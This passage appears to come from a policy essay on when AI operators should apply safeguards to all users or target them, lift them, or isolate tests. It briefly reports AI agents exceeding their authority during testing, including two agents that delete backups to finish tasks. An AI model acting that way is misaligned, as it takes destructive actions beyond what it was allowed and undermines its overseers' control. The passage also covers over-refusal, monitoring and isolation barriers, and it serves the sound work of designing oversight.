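**To reduce emotional harm from chatbots, developers should improve every copy and add help for people at evident risk.** Most people who come to harm may look like ordinary users until late, and a chatbot's tendency to encourage despair is the same in every copy. If the figures in the study of self-harm conversations are right, the improvement came from newer models that answered everyone better. The safeguard for everyone should be better answers rather than a refusal to discuss the subject, because refusing would abandon people when they seek support.

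Targeting can add to a blanket safeguard only if the response is gentle. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent, as OpenAI estimates, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, only about one in eight flagged users would actually show those signs. That is accurate enough for offering a crisis line, since a mistaken offer does little harm, but not for calling the police.

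**Because agents may exceed their authority in testing, companies should isolate every dangerous test.** Every copy of a model probably has this tendency, agents can share a discovery faster than staff can read about it, and isolation inconveniences a few researchers who work for the company causing the risk. The OpenAI case showed that isolation should rest on several independent barriers, with monitoring to detect when one fails. If a finished model still exceeds its authority in tests, the company should hold it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

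### When to switch, and when to switch back

An operator that starts with targeting can use the limits below to decide when to apply a safeguard to everyone. The limits are calculated from how incidents spread and how many cases targeting misses.

| What to measure | Apply a blanket safeguard if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed share, where cases spread | More than 1/R0 of the spread gets through | If R0 is 3, more than a third |
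| Missed share, where they do not | The cases missed exceed the number the operator can tolerate | With 50 attempts a year and at most two tolerable, more than 4% |
| Response time | It exceeds the time a case takes to do its harm or, for steady spread, that time divided by R0 | If a stolen key leads to three more over 12 hours, more than four hours |
| Repeat cases | Two unconnected copies fail in the same severe way, or the rate per use has not fallen after a month of removing cases | Two agents with different customers both delete backups to finish a task |

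The operator should compare these limits with its pessimistic estimates, and set them lower if the safeguard takes time to build. If a new classifier takes three weeks to build, a team that waits until containment has failed will have neither containment nor the classifier for three weeks.

None of these triggers suits a harm that must not happen even once. For such a harm, the operator has to start with a blanket safeguard and can narrow it as evidence accumulates. Anthropic did this with its Mythos-class models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company at first let only a handful of organisations use such a model, then released a public version less than three months later, once it had safeguards, which it later loosened. For a harm that people can recover from, it is better to start with a narrow safeguard and widen it later, because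 a blanket restriction imposed too early burdens many people before anyone knows whether they need it.

Lifting a safeguard needs different evidence from imposing one. A quiet period is not enough, because a safeguard that works also produces one. Any of the following would be a better reason:

- **A narrower measure covers the same danger.** The US government let Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return after Anthropic had a classifier for the reported technique, which dealt with the stated reason for the restriction.
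- **Most of what it blocks is harmless.** An operator can run a narrower filter silently beside the current one and have experts examine a sample of the requests on which they disagree. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals in a similar way, by letting their system record what it would have refused without refusing it.
- **The defect has gone.** Independent testers try to reproduce the failure in the corrected model by several routes and cannot.
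- **The safeguard no longer makes a difference.** If open models offer the same capability, refusing it mainly burdens honest users. The operator should first check whether other defences have caught up.

For recoverable harms, the operator can lift the safeguard for 1% of users first. If the system is used a billion times a month and one use in a million would be harmful without the safeguard, that 1% would produce about ten harmful cases a month, enough to show whether the old problem has returned. For catastrophic harms, the operator should rely on paid attackers and expert review, because a trial on real users could cause the disaster it is meant to rule out.

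An operator should lift a safeguard only when the incident rate falls well below the level that triggered it. If the operator imposes a safeguard at ten incidents per million uses and lifts it at nine, chance alone will make it switch on and off. The operator might wait for three per million instead. Every temporary measure should also have a review date and an owner who must justify renewing it, because the people it burdens often have no say in the decision.

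Published criteria would let outsiders judge whether a company is following its own rules. Anthropic has said it will resume general releases when its classifiers improve and may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Neither condition includes a number that outsiders could check. Anthropic could state how many hours of expert attack a classifier must withstand, and what share of harmless requests it may refuse, before the next model is released.
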